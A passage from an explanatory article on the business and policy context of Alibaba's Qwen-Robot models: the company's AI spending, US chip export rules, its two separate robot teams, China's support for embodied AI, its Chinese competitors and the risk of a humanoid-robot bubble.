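To help pay for the expansion, Alibaba sold new shares worth HK$80 billion in August 2026 and said all the proceeds would go to AI. Wu expects spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and the company's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. His target for 2030 is more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers. The cloud and chip business now brings in revenue at a rate of about $36 billion a year, even counting sales to other parts of Alibaba.

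Alibaba doesn't identify any of these sums as robotics spending. It reports its AI model labs together with its Qwen apps, so that group's losses probably include the cost of the Qwen-Robot suite. The mapping unit Amap, which has its own robot models, belongs to a different group, "All others", along with health care, entertainment and games. That group went from a profit of 0.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to a loss of 3.3 billion a year later. Alibaba attributes this mainly to "increased investment in technology businesses" but doesn't break down the spending.

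Alibaba could be spending little on robotics. In the September quarter, its capital spending over about nine seconds equalled the estimated cost of training the larger Qwen-RobotNav. Staff, data preparation and failed experiments would cost far more than that training run, but Alibaba could still develop several robot models without a visible effect on its accounts.

### Limits on computing power

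A shortage of chips could slow the business that robot models are supposed to support. On 16 November 2026, the US government published a rule requiring data centres anywhere in the world to have a licence to obtain advanced AI chips if they might supply computing power to companies in China. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get one.

Three days later, Wu said the rule would affect Alibaba's products and services the following year. According to 王, Wu cut the cloud growth target for the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. He also said Alibaba might reduce its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

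Alibaba is responding by making more of its own chips. It is already training its next Qwen model on them, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), and plans to start mass production of two newer chips in 2027. If this works, future robot models could also be built on a base model that doesn't depend on American hardware. But the Qwen team trained Qwen-RobotNav, part of the current suite, on Nvidia chips.

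Export controls may affect robot models less than chatbots, because a small cluster of chips is enough to train a model like Qwen-RobotNav. But robot models get much of their ability to process images and language from a general model, which takes far more computing power to train.

### Two robot teams in one company

Justin Lin, who had announced the Qwen team's robotics group, left Alibaba in March 2026, before the group released Qwen-VLA and the three-model suite.

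Amap, which also belongs to Alibaba, develops a separate family of models called ABot. The Qwen team compares its own models with two of them, ABot-N0 and ABot-M0.

Amap's and the Qwen team's robotics efforts continued to overlap after the launch. In July 2026, Amap presented ABot as a five-part framework that gives robots a unified "brain, body and limbs" (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba unit says 5-in-1 AI gives robots unified brain, body*). Amap argued that the industry lacked a complete system that could keep improving itself. The Qwen team had introduced its own suite five weeks earlier, and 李 had described it as the first complete set of embodied AI models in the Qwen family.

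Alibaba doesn't appear to have explained why it supports both model families. Amap already makes maps and guides people through cities, which explains its interest in navigation but not why it needs its own model for robot arms. Running two teams may be a sensible hedge while nobody knows which design works best. It also gives customers who want Alibaba's robot software two families to choose from.

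Alibaba has also invested in companies that make robots. It took part in a 2025 funding round for Unitree, whose Go2 robot was used in the team's trials of Qwen-RobotNav, and Alibaba Cloud led a round that year for X Square Robot, which develops robots and models. Alibaba owns about a third of Ant Group, the parent of Robbyant, which makes the LingBot-VLA model. These investments could make money for Alibaba even if customers choose another company's models.

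Alibaba's accounts don't show how much its stakes in robot companies are worth. The company earned 73.3 billion yuan in interest and investment income in the September quarter, more than its entire net profit. It said this came mainly from changes in the market value of its shareholdings but, according to 凤凰网, didn't say which ones.

### Embodied AI in the five-year plan

China's government named embodied AI as an industry of the future in its annual work report in March 2025. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee listed it among the technologies that should become new sources of growth in its recommendations for the current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The others were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and 6G mobile networks.

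The leadership uses this list to show local governments, banks and state investors what it wants them to support, but the list doesn't assign a budget to robotics. The largest related fund, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, covers several technologies. When officials announced it in March 2025, they expected it to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, mostly from local governments and private investors. Some cities have more specific funds, such as Beijing's 10-billion-yuan robotics fund.

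The state also helps with the shortage of robot data. In January 2025, a state-backed centre in Shanghai opened a training site for more than 100 humanoid robots from different manufacturers. Workers there guide the robots through tasks and record the movements. A single start-up would struggle to pay for so many, and a shared site can collect data from many types of robot.

Alibaba has benefited from similar work. The RoboMIND collection, part of the training data for both Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotWorld, came largely from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, another state-backed organization. But the Qwen team had to discard many of RoboMIND's episodes because of timing errors, so funding more recording won't solve the data shortage unless the recordings are accurate and use compatible formats.

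In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to spread AI through the economy. It called for national pilot bases for AI applications, which are meant for technologies that work in the laboratory but aren't ready for regular use. The National Pilot Base for Embodied Intelligence Applications, which supported the manipulation and navigation projects, appears to be part of this programme.

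This links the suite directly but modestly to national policy. The Qwen team's acknowledgement of the base doesn't show that the government commissioned the models, paid for their training or plans to use them. Alibaba would also have commercial reasons to build them without a five-year plan.

### How Chinese competitors approach robots

Large technology companies and specialist robot makers are both developing models for robots. The table lists five of Alibaba's Chinese competitors.

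| Company | Main business | Work on robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Games, messaging, cloud computing | Hy-Embodied models and a software platform for other companies' robots |
| ByteDance | TikTok, cloud computing | GR-3, a VLA tested on the company's own two-armed robot |
| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances, cars | Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a VLA with public weights |
| AgiBot | Humanoid robots | Its own models, and an open dataset of more than a million recordings |
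| Galbot | Wheeled robots with two arms | Models trained mainly on simulated data |

Tencent's and ByteDance's businesses are the most like Alibaba's, since both can sell cloud computing to the companies that use their models. Xiaomi can test robots in its own factories without first finding a customer. AgiBot and Galbot sell complete robots, so they can match a model to the robots' cameras and motors and collect data from robots in use. According to Omdia, AgiBot accounted for about 5,000 of the 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025.

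Alibaba used other companies' robots for its trials. This may help explain why the Qwen team put so much effort into a common format for movements, because a company that doesn't sell its own robot needs a model that works on other companies' robots. 李 described the suite as a "general base" for different kinds of robot, but Qwen-RobotManip still does poorly on a new arm without new demonstrations.

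Robot makers also have reasons not to depend on Alibaba. If AgiBot used Qwen-RobotManip through Alibaba's cloud, a competitor could rent the same model, and Alibaba could change the price. An open model such as Xiaomi's avoids the pricing problem, because anyone with the weights can keep running it.

### A strong industry or a bubble?

Optimists can point to China's experience with industrial robots. Factories in China installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, or 54% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Humanoids need motors, gears, sensors and batteries similar to those in industrial robots and electric cars. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that building Tesla's Optimus humanoid without Chinese suppliers would raise the cost of its parts from about $46,000 to $131,000.

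Open models are another advantage. A start-up can begin with a Qwen model instead of paying to train its own, and then publish a robot model that others can build on. Foreign companies benefit too, as Nvidia did with Qwen3-VL, but open release still makes Chinese models a common starting point for research.

Experience with factory robots is limited evidence of demand for robots that use embodied AI models. Most industrial robots reliably repeat a programmed movement thousands of times without a language model. An embodied AI model is worth paying for only where the objects or instructions keep changing, and today's models still often fail in those conditions.

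In November 2025, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that very similar humanoid robots could flood the market and leave less room for research. It counted more than 150 makers of humanoid robots, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. In March 2025, Allen Zhu of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures had already said that his firm was selling its stakes in humanoid companies because he couldn't see who would buy the robots.

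Unitree's 2026 application to sell shares in Shanghai supports both views. The company made a profit in 2025, and its revenue more than quadrupled to about 1.7 billion yuan. But most of its humanoid revenue came from research and education rather than from businesses using the robots for work. Laboratories can keep buying robots for years, but they are a much smaller market than factories or homes. Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter was about 30 times Unitree's 2025 revenue.

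The Qwen-Robot suite is good evidence that Chinese teams can develop robot models quickly. Within eight months of Lin's announcement, the Qwen team had used public robot recordings and an open base model to build the leading generalist entry on RoboChallenge. But other teams can do the same with public material, and the frequent changes at the top of the leaderboards suggest that they are, which makes it harder for any company to charge much for its model.

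The suite provides much less evidence of demand. Alibaba hasn't named the pilot customers or said whether they pay, and at a 45% success rate on RoboChallenge's tasks, a person would have to finish more than half of them. Customers renewing their contracts after a trial, or ordering more robots because the first ones saved money, would be evidence of demand.

Alibaba could withstand a collapse better than most of the 150 humanoid makers. It would lose some cloud customers, and its stakes in Unitree and X Square Robot might lose value, but its main income comes from elsewhere. The start-ups that rent its computing power usually have only their robots to sell.
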